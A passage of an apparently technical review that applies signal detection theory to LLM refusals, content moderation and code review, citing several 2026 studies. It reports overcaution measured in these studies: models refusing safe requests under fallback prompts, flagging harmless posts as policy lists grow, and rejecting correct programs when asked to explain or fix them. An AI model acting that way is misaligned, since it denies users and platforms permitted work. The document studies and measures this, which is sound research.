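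Prompt family affected the criterion more than clarity did. The criterion averaged 0.553 under answer-first prompts and 0.302 under refuse-first prompts, and it was higher under answer-first prompts in all 13 models. Family also affected discriminability (d′) somewhat, which averaged 2.46 under answer-first prompts, 2.25 under evidence-first prompts and 2.28 under clarify-first prompts. Most other pairs of families did not differ significantly in d′, and the direction of the difference varied from model to model. Prompts can therefore change discriminability, but this experiment gave no way to predict which prompt would improve it for a given model.

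Changing the model affected d′ far more than changing the prompt did. Among the models tested on all 850 requests, average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. A developer whose model has a d′ of 1 has more to gain from replacing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

### How a default rule moves doubtful cases

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's example of a fallback, the model must refuse whenever it is unsure. In signal detection terms, this lowers the threshold for refusal to the bottom of the range where the model is unsure. The rule adds no information about which of the doubtful items are unsafe, so the model refuses more safe and unsafe items alike.

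How many unsafe and safe items a threshold flags depends on the share of traffic that is unsafe. Under the equal-variance model, an unsafe item is exp(d′ × c) times as likely as a safe one to produce evidence exactly at the threshold. With the average d′ and c under vague prompts, this ratio is about 3.3. If half of all items are unsafe, an item at the threshold is unsafe about three times in four, so refusing it is a reasonable bet. If 1% are unsafe, the odds are about 30 to 1 that it is safe.

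However, the experiment did not really test a refuse-by-default rule. None of the 24 fallback prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth list contains one. More than half of them recommend a clarifying question when something important is unclear, and one warns against refusing harmless analysis that merely mentions unsafe content. Since a clarifying question did not count as a refusal, these prompts should, if anything, have raised the criterion, but it fell.

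One possible reason is that the fallback prompts mention refusal more often. In the evidence-first family, for example, two of the three fallback prompts include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests, while the explicit versions only advise holding back unsupported answers. The response counts fit this explanation. Across all the requests in the study, including a third set about conflicting instructions, direct compliance fell from 46.0% under vague prompts to 41.0% under fallback prompts, while refusals rose from 14.5% to 17.4%. Clarifying questions hardly changed, at 34.4% and 35.1%. A true refuse-by-default rule would probably lower the criterion further, but that is still a prediction. Developers can't judge a fallback by its stated purpose, since these were meant mostly to add nuance but on average made models refuse more.

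### Weak points in the measurement

The automated judge is the most obvious source of error. One person labelled 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the judge on 72 (68.6%). The judge did better at separating refusals from all other responses, which is the only distinction the signal detection analysis needs. It recognised 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals. But of the 27 responses that the person called safe help, it labelled six as refusals and only five as safe help. If some prompts make models decline more gently, by offering an alternative, the judge's inconsistency in separating refusals from safe help could look like a change in the criterion. The check did not cover any of the ten open models, which supplied most of the evidence.

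The results for the frontier models rest on very few requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of the requests were unsafe, so one changed response to an unsafe request could move a model's hit rate by 12.5 points. The main pattern held on these 28 requests and also for the ten open models on the full set, where clarity explained 26% of the remaining variation in c and 0.2% of that in d′. The exact d′ values changed with the set of requests because blatant requests are easier to recognise than subtle ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, is therefore not comparable with Gemma's 3.02.

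Finding no significant change in d′ also doesn't show that d′ stayed the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth do not report an equivalence test, which would check whether any change is too small to matter. The averages make a large general improvement unlikely, but they don't rule out gains for particular models, or for particular kinds of request that an average over 850 requests would hide.

### From refusing requests to labelling posts

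Applying the exact figures from chat models to moderation is risky for two reasons. A chat model that receives a doubtful request can ask what the user wants or help with part of it, while a model that labels posts usually has to choose a label. Developers also train chat models heavily on when to refuse, so a system prompt adjusts behavior the model has already learned.

A more important difference is how much the prompt can add to what the model already knows. HarmBench and XSTest use widely shared ideas of harm, which appear throughout models' training data, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts contained little that would help a model recognise an unsafe request. A platform's policy can contain rules that nobody could guess, such as an exception for a single welcome message in a spam policy. If the prompt includes such a rule and the model applies it, the model will agree with the platform's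 labels more often, and measured d′ will rise. Çelebi and Penczynski's contrast between familiar promises and an unfamiliar rating scale is consistent with this. The refusal result therefore applies better to prompts that restate common ideas of harm at greater length than to prompts that supply a rule the model lacks.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested whether models apply an unusual rule once they have it. They gave four models the same content under three separate rules. The first covers harsh surface language, but not mild, joking or quoted uses. The second covers harmful intent by the writer, and the third covers practical instructions for causing harm. A model that follows the rules should change its verdict on a post when the rules call for different labels.

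The models often gave the same verdict even when the rules called for different ones, most clearly when the rules on intent and on practical instructions disagreed. They also flagged too much under the rule on surface language, including jokes and quotations that it explicitly exempts, and missed implicit hostility under the rule on intent. On a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.57 under the surface rule. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of harmless comments not flagged, so the model must have flagged at least 43% of the harmless comments. Under the rule on intent, its recall was 0.25 and its accuracy 0.92, so it flagged at most 8% of them.

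Changing the rule therefore changed how readily the model flagged comments, and by far more than clarity did in the refusal study. But the model's decisions also seem to have depended partly on how offensive a comment sounded, whichever rule it was given. Lowering the threshold under the rule on intent would catch more hostile comments, but it would also flag many crude, friendly ones. To separate the two better, the model would have to weigh the evidence differently.

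In this study, GPT-4.1 scored every item on six features, such as offensive wording and neutral reporting, and fixed cut-offs turned the scores into labels. No person labelled the full datasets under each rule. Where Zhang and colleagues could compare the labels with a dataset's original categories, the two matched on 86% of items for surface language, 75% for intent and 70% for practical instructions. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the labels.

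Labelled examples are one kind of prompt detail that can raise discriminability. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, which is a labelling task like moderation. The models did badly, and several favoured the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. This gives a negative d′, which changing the threshold cannot fix. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, but two examples hardly helped.

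The models already had information that their answers did not reflect. Simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activity separated the chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35, while Gemma 3 12B's own answers scored −0.81 after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A d′ calculated from verdicts can therefore fall well short of what the model could support. A better prompt might improve the verdicts, but the examples closed only part of the gap. Gemma 3 4B still scored below zero on the chat messages with 16 examples.

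### Whether signal detection theory fits language models

All of this treats d′ and c as properties that can move independently. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested that idea by intervening inside language models. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was a wise choice in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They computed the right answers with a fixed rule based on what each tool does. Most models said "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

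For four of the models, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the model's own "yes" answers from its "no" answers. Adding this pattern while the model ran made it readier to say "yes". They then trained an ordinary copy of each model to imitate the altered one. The copies were also readier to say "yes", and their sensitivity did not change significantly, although an equivalence test was conclusive for only two of the four. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity in all four models and also moved the criterion. Readiness to say "yes" can therefore change without a change in sensitivity, at least when researchers manipulate the model directly, while raising sensitivity took new information about which answers were right.

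The copies also acted more readily in all 23 comparisons that Dong and colleagues scored on other test sets, such as deciding whether to call a piece of software. Accuracy rose where a copy had acted too rarely before and mostly fell or stayed level where it had acted too often, as the theory predicts when only the criterion shifts.

#### When the two groups spread unequally

The formulas for d′ and c assume equal spreads, and a short calculation gives the error in d′ when that assumption fails. Let s be the spread of the harmless group divided by that of the violating group. A pure change of threshold then shifts d′ by

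Δd′ = (s − 1) × Δz(FA)

With equal spreads, s is 1 and d′ stays put. Otherwise a lower threshold can produce an apparent gain or loss in discriminability.

Dong and colleagues found a case in which d′ rose without an improvement in discrimination. On a test of whether a puzzle contains enough information to solve, one of their copies had a criterion 1.99 lower than the original model's and a d′ 0.72 higher. But its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was about 0.01 lower. Given the original model's s of 1.42 on this test, the shift in the criterion alone would be expected to raise d′ by about 0.69.

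Unequal spreads may be common. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three small models factual questions and tested how well the probability a model gave its answer separated right answers from wrong ones. In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and setting, s was below 1, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84. In such cases, lowering the threshold would make d′ appear to fall. Moderation verdicts may behave differently, because the signal in Cacioli's tests was whether the model's own answer was correct, not a property of someone else's post. Dong and colleagues found values of s both above and below 1 for a single model, depending on the test.

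The formula also shows how much the assumption of equal spreads matters for the results above. In the refusal study, the average false-alarm rate rose only from about 4.6% to 5.8%, a change of 0.12 in z(FA). For s between 0.6 and 1.4, the error in d′ is at most about 0.05. This is as large as the change that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured, so unequal spreads could have masked a slight real improvement, but not a substantial one.

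Kumar and colleagues' toxicity test is more vulnerable to this problem because its false-alarm rate rose far more. An s of 1.2 would be enough to produce nearly all of the apparent gain in d′. The test's d′ stayed steady across thresholds, which suggests that s is close to 1, but this evidence covers only the prompt with the definition.

#### Settings and prompts that move both

Cacioli had expected *temperature*, which sets how much randomness enters the choice of each next token, to change only the criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 did move the criterion, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one of them fell from 59% correct answers to 34%. A higher temperature changes which answers the model writes, so the answers being judged change along with the judgments.

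The same problem can arise in moderation when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A developer can avoid it by reading the scores for "yes" and "no" directly, because temperature divides both scores by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking of the posts.

In a smaller exploratory test, Cacioli also tried system prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answering, but they produced no orderly shift in the criterion. The cautious prompt moved the criterion by only 0.01 to 0.11, while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25 and one model refused to answer 10.6% of the questions. This conflicts with Gupta and Tanwisuth's result, although Cacioli's models were small and the task was trivia. Telling a weak model to be careful can apparently disrupt its answers without making it usefully more careful. Laubrock's results fall between these two. Changing the order of the answer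 options, or stating what share of the texts were AI-written, should have moved only the criterion, and Laubrock found that it "approximately" did.

#### What the criterion contains

The criterion reflects every tendency toward one answer, including those unrelated to caution. Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models their question in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. A reluctant model should then answer "yes" more often. Four models, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and one GLM-4 model, mostly answered "no" both times, so their apparent reluctance was largely a bias toward the word "no". Under the same policy, a moderation model with this bias would miss violations when the question is "Does this post break the rules?" and flag too much when it is "Is this post allowed?"

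The order of the answer options can matter as much. In Laubrock's study, the base version of the open model OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. A developer who adds a paragraph of definitions and also rephrases the final question can't tell which change affected the flagging rate.

The answers a model can choose from also affect how readily it acts. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on decisions about calling a software tool. When it judged a single statement, its criterion was −1.15, meaning it was very ready to act. When it could also ask a question or decline, the criterion moved to +0.02 because it chose to ask a question in many doubtful cases. Adding "send to a human reviewer" to a moderation prompt could likewise reduce automatic flags without changing the model's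 assessment of each post.

A model's criterion on one task is also a poor predictor of its criterion on another. Across 18 models, Dong and colleagues found that sensitivity on their tool questions predicted sensitivity on three of four other tests, with correlations of about 0.7. For the criterion, the correlation was close to zero on two of the tests, weak on a third, and 0.51 on the fourth, though three models accounted for most of that last correlation. A model that flags hate speech too readily may therefore flag spam too rarely.

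Dong and colleagues also moved the threshold directly by adding a constant, chosen using fifty labelled examples, to the score of one answer. Across 20 combinations of model and test, this improved balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) in five and never made it clearly worse.

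## Why longer lists of harms can produce false alarms

Adding ten kinds of harm to a policy prompt gives the model more rules that a post might break and more words and topics that a post might resemble. The model may also infer from the longer list that harmful posts are common. Any of these effects could make it flag more harmless posts, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### More rules to break

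Suppose a model checks each item against k rules and flags it if at least one seems to apply. Suppose also that it wrongly applies each rule to a share f of harmless items, and that its errors on different rules are independent. The chance that it correctly rejects one rule is 1 − f, and the chance that it correctly rejects all of them is (1 − f)^k. The false-alarm rate for the whole list is therefore

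1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 0.3%, ten rules give a false-alarm rate of about 3.0% and twenty give about 5.8%. In the earlier example with 9,900 harmless posts, the model would wrongly flag about 30 posts with one rule and about 577 with twenty.

False alarms under different rules probably overlap, because a crude joke that looks like harassment may also look like hate speech. If each of k rules has a false-alarm rate of f, the combined rate is f when the model makes its mistakes on the same items under every rule, and k × f when it never makes two mistakes on the same item. The true rate lies between these bounds.

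| Number of rules | Always the same items | Errors confined to 5% of harmless items | Independent errors | Never the same item twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 13.9% | 15.0% |

The third column shows an invented case between the extremes, in which 95% of harmless items never look like violations. The model wrongly applies each rule to 6% of the rest, which again averages 0.3% of all harmless items per rule. The total false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%, so later rules add fewer false alarms than early ones.

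False alarms under different rules may overlap in this way, since some items seem to mislead almost every judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On the errors that the Jev model made most confidently, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. This result measures overlap between models rather than between rules, and part of it may come from human raters following conventions that the written criteria left out. But a post that misleads several models under one rule could plausibly mislead one model under several rules.

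Extra rules also tend to cover rarer harms. Suppose a new rule covers a harm that appears in one post in 10,000, and the model recognises it 80% of the time. In 10,000 posts, the rule would catch 0.8 violations on average and could add as many as 30 false alarms.

This applies only to lists in which any single entry is enough for a flag. If a policy lists conditions that must all hold, a model that applies them strictly can only flag fewer posts as the list grows. Exceptions also reduce flagging, as in the Bluesky experiment by Majumdar and colleagues. On posts that human annotators had found entirely safe, adding only the reasons behind the rules slightly increased flagging in some models, while adding the detailed rules sharply reduced it. The formula depends on the number of separate grounds for flagging, which can stay the same while the text gets much longer.

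### Whether models treat a list this way

A language model doesn't have to check rules one by one, but some systems are designed to make it do so. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,000 policies with about twenty rules each. In one of its two protocols, the model judges a single rule per call and a program combines the answers. In the other, the model reads the whole policy and lists every rule that a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest of three levels. A model that judged each of twenty rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right about as often. A small error rate per rule can therefore produce frequent errors per policy, though GPT-5.5's score counts misses as well as false alarms.

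The closest test in moderation comes from *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), which compared prompts containing all of a Reddit community's rules with prompts containing only the rules a search step selected. With the selected rules, the share of rule-abiding comments wrongly flagged fell from about 37% to about 12% for Jev-compact, a version of Jev, and from about 32% to about 8% for a second model, Laya. Jev-compact also got fewer of the rule-breaking comments right (28.7% instead of 43.9%), while Laya got very few right either way (6.3% and 6.9%).

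With fewer rules, the model raised far fewer false alarms, as the formula predicts. However, the search step also chose which rules the model received, and it may have dropped some that a comment had broken. Randomly removing rules from the lists used for harmless comments would show more clearly how much of the drop in false alarms came from list length alone.

Soemer and Mihaljević's antisemitism experiment is partial evidence against the formula. Resources much larger than the taxonomies brought no further measurable gain, although under the formula each extra entry should have given the model another chance to find a match. The evidence is only partial because the extra entries may have described posts that the models already caught, and models may leave much of a long text unused.

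*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a safety model trained to apply policies that users write. Its 8-billion-parameter version identified exactly which rules were broken in 77.1% of test cases overall and in 77.2% of those with 51 to 100 rules. If the model had the same independent chance of error on each rule, this score would fall steeply as policies got longer. For example, 99% accuracy per rule would give 82% for twenty rules but only 47% for 75. The long and short policies were tested on different items, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that training can prevent much of the expected decline.

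#### One rule per call or all rules at once

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from researchers at Peking University and Tencent, compared these two methods directly, though for grading chatbot answers and not for moderation. It reports that on medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict with both methods on 88.7% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time. On answers to scientific questions, which the model scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between the two methods' scores grew from 0.20 to 0.36 as the number of criteria rose from two to eight.

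Judging criteria together moved scores in both directions. In one example with three criteria, one score rose from 3 to 4 and another fell from 3 to 2. A longer list can therefore make verdicts less stable without making them harsher. Neither method was clearly more accurate. Qwen3-8B matched the GPT-4.1 reference more often when judging all criteria together (77.3% against 72.9%), while Qwen3-32B matched it slightly more often with one criterion per call (83.0% against 81.5%).

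Judging every rule in one call can also make the verdicts less independent of each other. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that compare pairs of AI responses, found that judging all criteria in one call generally made models less sensitive to cases where one response was better on one criterion and worse on another, even though the prompt told them to treat each criterion separately. If moderation models behave the same way, their errors on different rules would overlap more in a single call, which would limit the total number of false alarms. Splitting a policy into one call per rule could then increase false alarms, even if each verdict was as accurate as before.

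#### A definition made of conditions

La Rocca, Corso and Pierri (2025), in *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube*, gave five open models the transcripts, descriptions and comments of 2,515 videos, 897 of them labelled as conspiracy content. One prompt asked whether the video talked about a conspiracy theory. The other first gave an academic definition with five properties, such as opposing accepted accounts of events and describing malevolent or forbidden acts. A model that required all five properties should have flagged fewer videos with this prompt.

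| Model | Recall, question only | Recall, definition | False-alarm rate, question only (calculated) | False-alarm rate, definition (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 96.8% | 94.4% | about 74% | about 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 85.2% | about 39% | about 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 91.4% | about 38% | about 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 88.7% | about 21% | about 45% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 64.9% | 94.9% | about 49% | about 80% |

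The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of conspiracy videos. Three of the five models flagged more videos when the prompt included the definition. If they had treated its properties as conditions a video must meet, they would probably have flagged fewer. They may instead have treated each property as one more sign of a conspiracy theory. Mistral's d′, which measures how well it distinguished conspiracy videos from others, was about 1.3 with either prompt, so the definition mainly changed how readily it flagged videos.

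The two models that flagged less had started with the highest recall. The effect of the text therefore seems to depend on the model's existing tendencies, as it did with the hate speech definitions. La Rocca and colleagues hypothesize that training may have biased models towards flagging misinformation. They also reviewed a sample of errors and found many wrong or debatable labels, partly because the original annotators had seen only the first 1,000 characters of each transcript.

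### Alarming words and topics

Quoted insults, friendly profanity and reclaimed slurs contain alarming words without the harm that usually goes with them. A model that relies on such words will flag harmless posts under rules that don't cover those posts. Zhang and colleagues give the most direct evidence of this in their study, which used separate rules for harsh wording, harmful intent and practical instructions.

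Some items in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, broke the rule on intent but not the rule on instructions, or the reverse. The four models gave the right pair of verdicts on only 6% to 17% of these items. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, flagged a question about how to get away with murder as breaking both rules. The question expresses a harmful intention, but the rule on instructions exempts content that only requests guidance. The same model flagged a user's question about which piracy websites to avoid, apparently because it mentioned piracy.

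Whether the models flagged too much or too little also depended on the data. Under the rule on wording, every model produced far more false alarms than misses on both ToxicChat and a set of news comments. Under the other two rules, the models mostly missed violations in the news comments. On ToxicChat, three of the four models flagged too much under those two rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed many violations. Alarming language can explain the false alarms under the rule on wording, but it doesn't always make models flag too much.

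#### How the reference labels work

The labels in this study rest on six features, which GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 10 without seeing the rules. Zhang and colleagues call the method Diagnostic Evaluation of COntent (DECO). The features are:

- how offensive the wording is
- how far the subject concerns harm
- how strongly the author supports what the text describes
- how far the text gives steps or methods
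- how vivid and concrete it is
- how far the author criticises the subject or reports it neutrally

A text breaks the rule on wording if its first score is above 2. It breaks the rule on intent if it scores above 3 for both harmful subject and support, and its support score exceeds its score for criticism or neutrality by more than 2. The low cut-off for wording makes it less likely that the models only appeared to flag too much because a text needed extreme language to be labelled a violation. The main patterns remained under stricter cut-offs.

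Five annotators with research backgrounds in language processing checked 200 items, chosen to include many on which the rules disagreed. They saw neither the scores nor the models' verdicts. Their majority verdict matched the DECO label on 82% of items for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70%, 71% and 83% of items, respectively. The majority figures somewhat overstate agreement because they leave out items without a clear majority and items that most annotators called uncertain. Still, the check supports the labels, especially those for instructions, which matters because the models confused instructions with intent most often.

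#### Verdicts that outlast the rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the rule that justifies it. They took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rule, so that the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B then answered "safe" in 64% of cases, its reasoning version in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, in only 36%.

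Some of the remaining flags may have been justified, if another rule covered the same conduct. But when Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, the models answered "safe" by default. This may mean that a list of rules makes a model more likely to flag, and that its verdict then depends more on the content of the conversation than on which rules are listed. The order of the rules also affected the verdicts. When the researchers shuffled the rules, the average consistency of the verdicts ranged from 66% to 89% across four models.

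#### False alarms without offensive words

Offensive words explain only some false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether comments that human annotators had judged harmless were toxic. The false-alarm rate was higher for comments with offensive terms, but comments without them were so much more common that they produced roughly half of all false alarms. In one such case, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are."

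To look for other triggers, the researchers prompted three models to invent a scenario for each comment, describing who had written it and in what situation, and measured which topics the models added. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories appeared more strongly in the scenarios for wrongly flagged comments than in those for correctly passed comments. The scenarios don't show how a model reached its verdict, because it wrote them in response to a separate prompt.

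A controlled test gives better evidence that the topic itself matters. Wang and colleagues added a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that the comment came from a discussion about a given topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, mentioning politics raised the false-alarm rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.60 for Llama-3.1 8B. Mentioning Republicans raised it by 0.16, 1.16 and 1.06 points respectively, and mentioning Democrats had a smaller effect in all three models. These shifts are small, but a one-point increase on 9,900 harmless posts means 99 more false alarms.

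Wang and colleagues put the topic next to the comment and listed no harms in their prompts, so it is an inference that a topic named in the policy has the same effect. If it does, a new rule should add the most false alarms when it introduces a new subject. Ten rules about different kinds of insult would mostly flag the same rude but harmless posts, whereas one new rule about election misinformation could lead the model to flag ordinary political talk.

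### The share of harmful items a model expects

A prompt that describes dozens of harms may also raise the model's estimate of how common violations are, which would justify flagging items on weaker evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item violates the policy equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the expected prevalence rises from 1% to 4%, the starting odds rise from 1:99 to 1:24, and evidence about a quarter as strong is enough to reach the same final odds.

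That change would be almost enough to explain the worked example at the start, where the detailed prompt lowered the criterion by 0.52 with d′ at 2.83. Lowering the criterion by that amount reduces the required strength of evidence by a factor of exp(2.83 × 0.52), or about 4.4. A modest change in a model's prior could therefore greatly change how often it flags content.

Laubrock measured how models respond when a prompt states a rate. In the experiment on German texts by people and AI, some prompts said that about 20% of the texts were AI-written and others said 80%. An ideal judge who accepts the stated rate would give 16 times higher odds of "AI" with the second prompt, a difference of 2.77 in the natural logarithm of the odds. Before assistant training, all six models moved too little, by 0.18 to 1.40. After training, five moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93, while OLMo 3 Think still moved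 too little, by 1.21.

The size of the overreaction depended on the wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, Gemma 3 4B's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 and OLMo 2's from 5.39 to 4.37, both still above 2.77. The trained models also gave more extreme scores overall, so part of the larger shift reflects a change of scale. Relative to how much each model's scores varied between texts, the stated rate had more influence after training in five of the six families with the original wording, and in one of the three families Laubrock tested with the other wording.

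Laubrock's prompts concerned AI authorship, which is not a moderation category, and they stated a rate as a percentage. A moderation policy can name fifty harms without saying how often any of them occurs, so it is only a hypothesis that a list of harms has a similar effect by implying a rate. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment kept flagging after the relevant rule was removed, which fits the hypothesis, but reliance on alarming content would explain that equally well.

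A developer could tell these explanations apart by adding rules on subjects unrelated to the items, such as rules on counterfeit medicine for a football forum. The model would find almost nothing to match in these rules, in wording or topic, so if false alarms still rose, the likelier cause would be the length of the list or the expectation of harm. Adding the same amount of neutral text to another copy of the prompt would then show whether length alone was responsible.

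## What changes when the model must explain its verdict

Even a prompt that adds no policy can change how often a model flags posts. Developers often ask the model for more than a verdict, such as a reason to show the user, an analysis before the answer, or an edit that would bring the post within the rules. These requests add no definitions or new categories of harm, so any change in the verdicts must come from the extra work or from what the request suggests to the model.

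The most direct comparison comes from code review, where a model reads a description of what a program should do and decides whether the program does it. As in moderation, the model checks an item against a written standard, but researchers can be more certain of the right answer because they can run the program.

### A verdict, a reason and a repair

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models short, correct Python programs from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They asked only whether the code met the requirement in one prompt, also asked for an explanation in another, and asked for both an explanation and a corrected version in the full prompt. On HumanEval, GPT-4o judged 52.4% of the programs correct when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and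 11.0% with the full prompt.

The other two models changed much less. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 59.1% with the bare question to 53.0% with the full prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78.0% to 67.0%. On MBPP, asking for an explanation raised Claude's score from 56.9% to 66.1%, but the full prompt lowered it to 55.3%.

Jin and Chen call rejecting a correct program a "false negative" because "correct" is their positive class. In moderation the model looks for violations, so finding a fault in a program corresponds to flagging a post. Rejecting a correct program is therefore a false alarm, and accepting a faulty one is a miss. The 2025 experiment included no faulty programs, so it could not test whether the longer prompts also helped the models catch more bugs.

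Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, filled that gap by pairing every correct program with a faulty version and testing five models. These are the results on HumanEval's 164 pairs:

| Model | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with explanation | False alarms: with explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | Misses: with explanation | Misses: with explanation and fix |
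|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o caught four more faulty programs and rejected 77 more correct ones with the full prompt than with the bare question. The full prompt lowered the calculated criterion, c, in all five models, which means they rejected programs more readily. The drop was about 0.2 for Gemini and Mistral and about 1.0 for GPT-4o. Calculated discriminability, d′, rose from about 2.6 to 2.9 for Claude, stayed at about 2.0 for Gemini and fell for the other three. Claude's gain comes from missing three fewer bugs, so it could easily be due to chance.

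The direction of the change is better established than its size. The 2025 figures imply that GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of HumanEval's correct programs when given the bare question, but the rate in the later study was 26.2%.

### Whether a request for a repair implies a fault

The full prompt produced more false alarms than the bare question in all 15 combinations of model and collection. Asking only for an explanation raised false alarms in eight combinations, lowered them in six and left them unchanged in one.

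The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The explanation prompt required the model to justify its verdict whether it accepted or rejected the code. In the full prompt, the later steps applied only to a rejection, as in "If your answer was NO, please fix the code". This request may hint that faults are common, even though it doesn't presuppose one. A "yes" leaves two of the three steps empty, and in the text that models learn from, people who ask for a fix usually have something broken. The experiment can't separate the effect of the repair request from that of the one-sided request for reasons, because the full prompt contained both.

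Extra reasoning is a less likely cause, although Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts encourage deeper auditing. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the model gave its verdict before writing an explanation, though it had already read the request for one. A moderation prompt that ends with "if the post breaks a rule, name the rule and suggest an edit" has the same structure. A developer can avoid the problem by asking for the verdict alone and requesting the reason in a second call.

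The explanations were often poor evidence of a fault. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main complaint. In 48.2% the complaint was a supposed logic error, often without an example that would prove it, and in 14.1% it was based on a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some explanations contradicted their verdicts. This happened 61 times with GPT-4o, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that it described as correct. Gemini mostly did the reverse, approving programs while describing faults in them.

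A model can also give the wrong reason for a correct flag. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, it identified the right symptom, such as incorrect output, in 98.2% of cases but the right kind of bug in only 59.1%. GPT-4o also graded the explanations, so these figures are approximate. A platform that sends such explanations to users could cite the wrong rule when it correctly removes a post.

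Jin and Chen's remedy was to run the program with and without the proposed repair, and to overturn the rejection if the original passed the tests and the repair made no meaningful difference. The average false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while no model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any collection. Part of this improvement comes from using the benchmark's own tests, which come close to supplying the answer, and moderators have no equivalent test to run on a post.

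### Reasoning before the verdict

When the model reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning can affect the verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts with and without this reasoning on two tasks. In safety detection, the model decided whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply was unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decided whether a supplied document supported an answer.

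In both conditions, the researchers obtained a score from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. With reasoning off, they ended the prompt with the opening of the answer, so that the next token had to be the label. With reasoning on, they let the model finish its analysis and then added the same opening. For models that reason by default, they switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section.

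The setting with the largest reported loss used Llama-3-8B, which the researchers had trained further for safety detection. The figures are averages over nine datasets:

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall with false alarms held to 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall with false alarms held to 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall with false alarms held to 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |
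| Area under the ROC curve | 0.855 | 0.884 |

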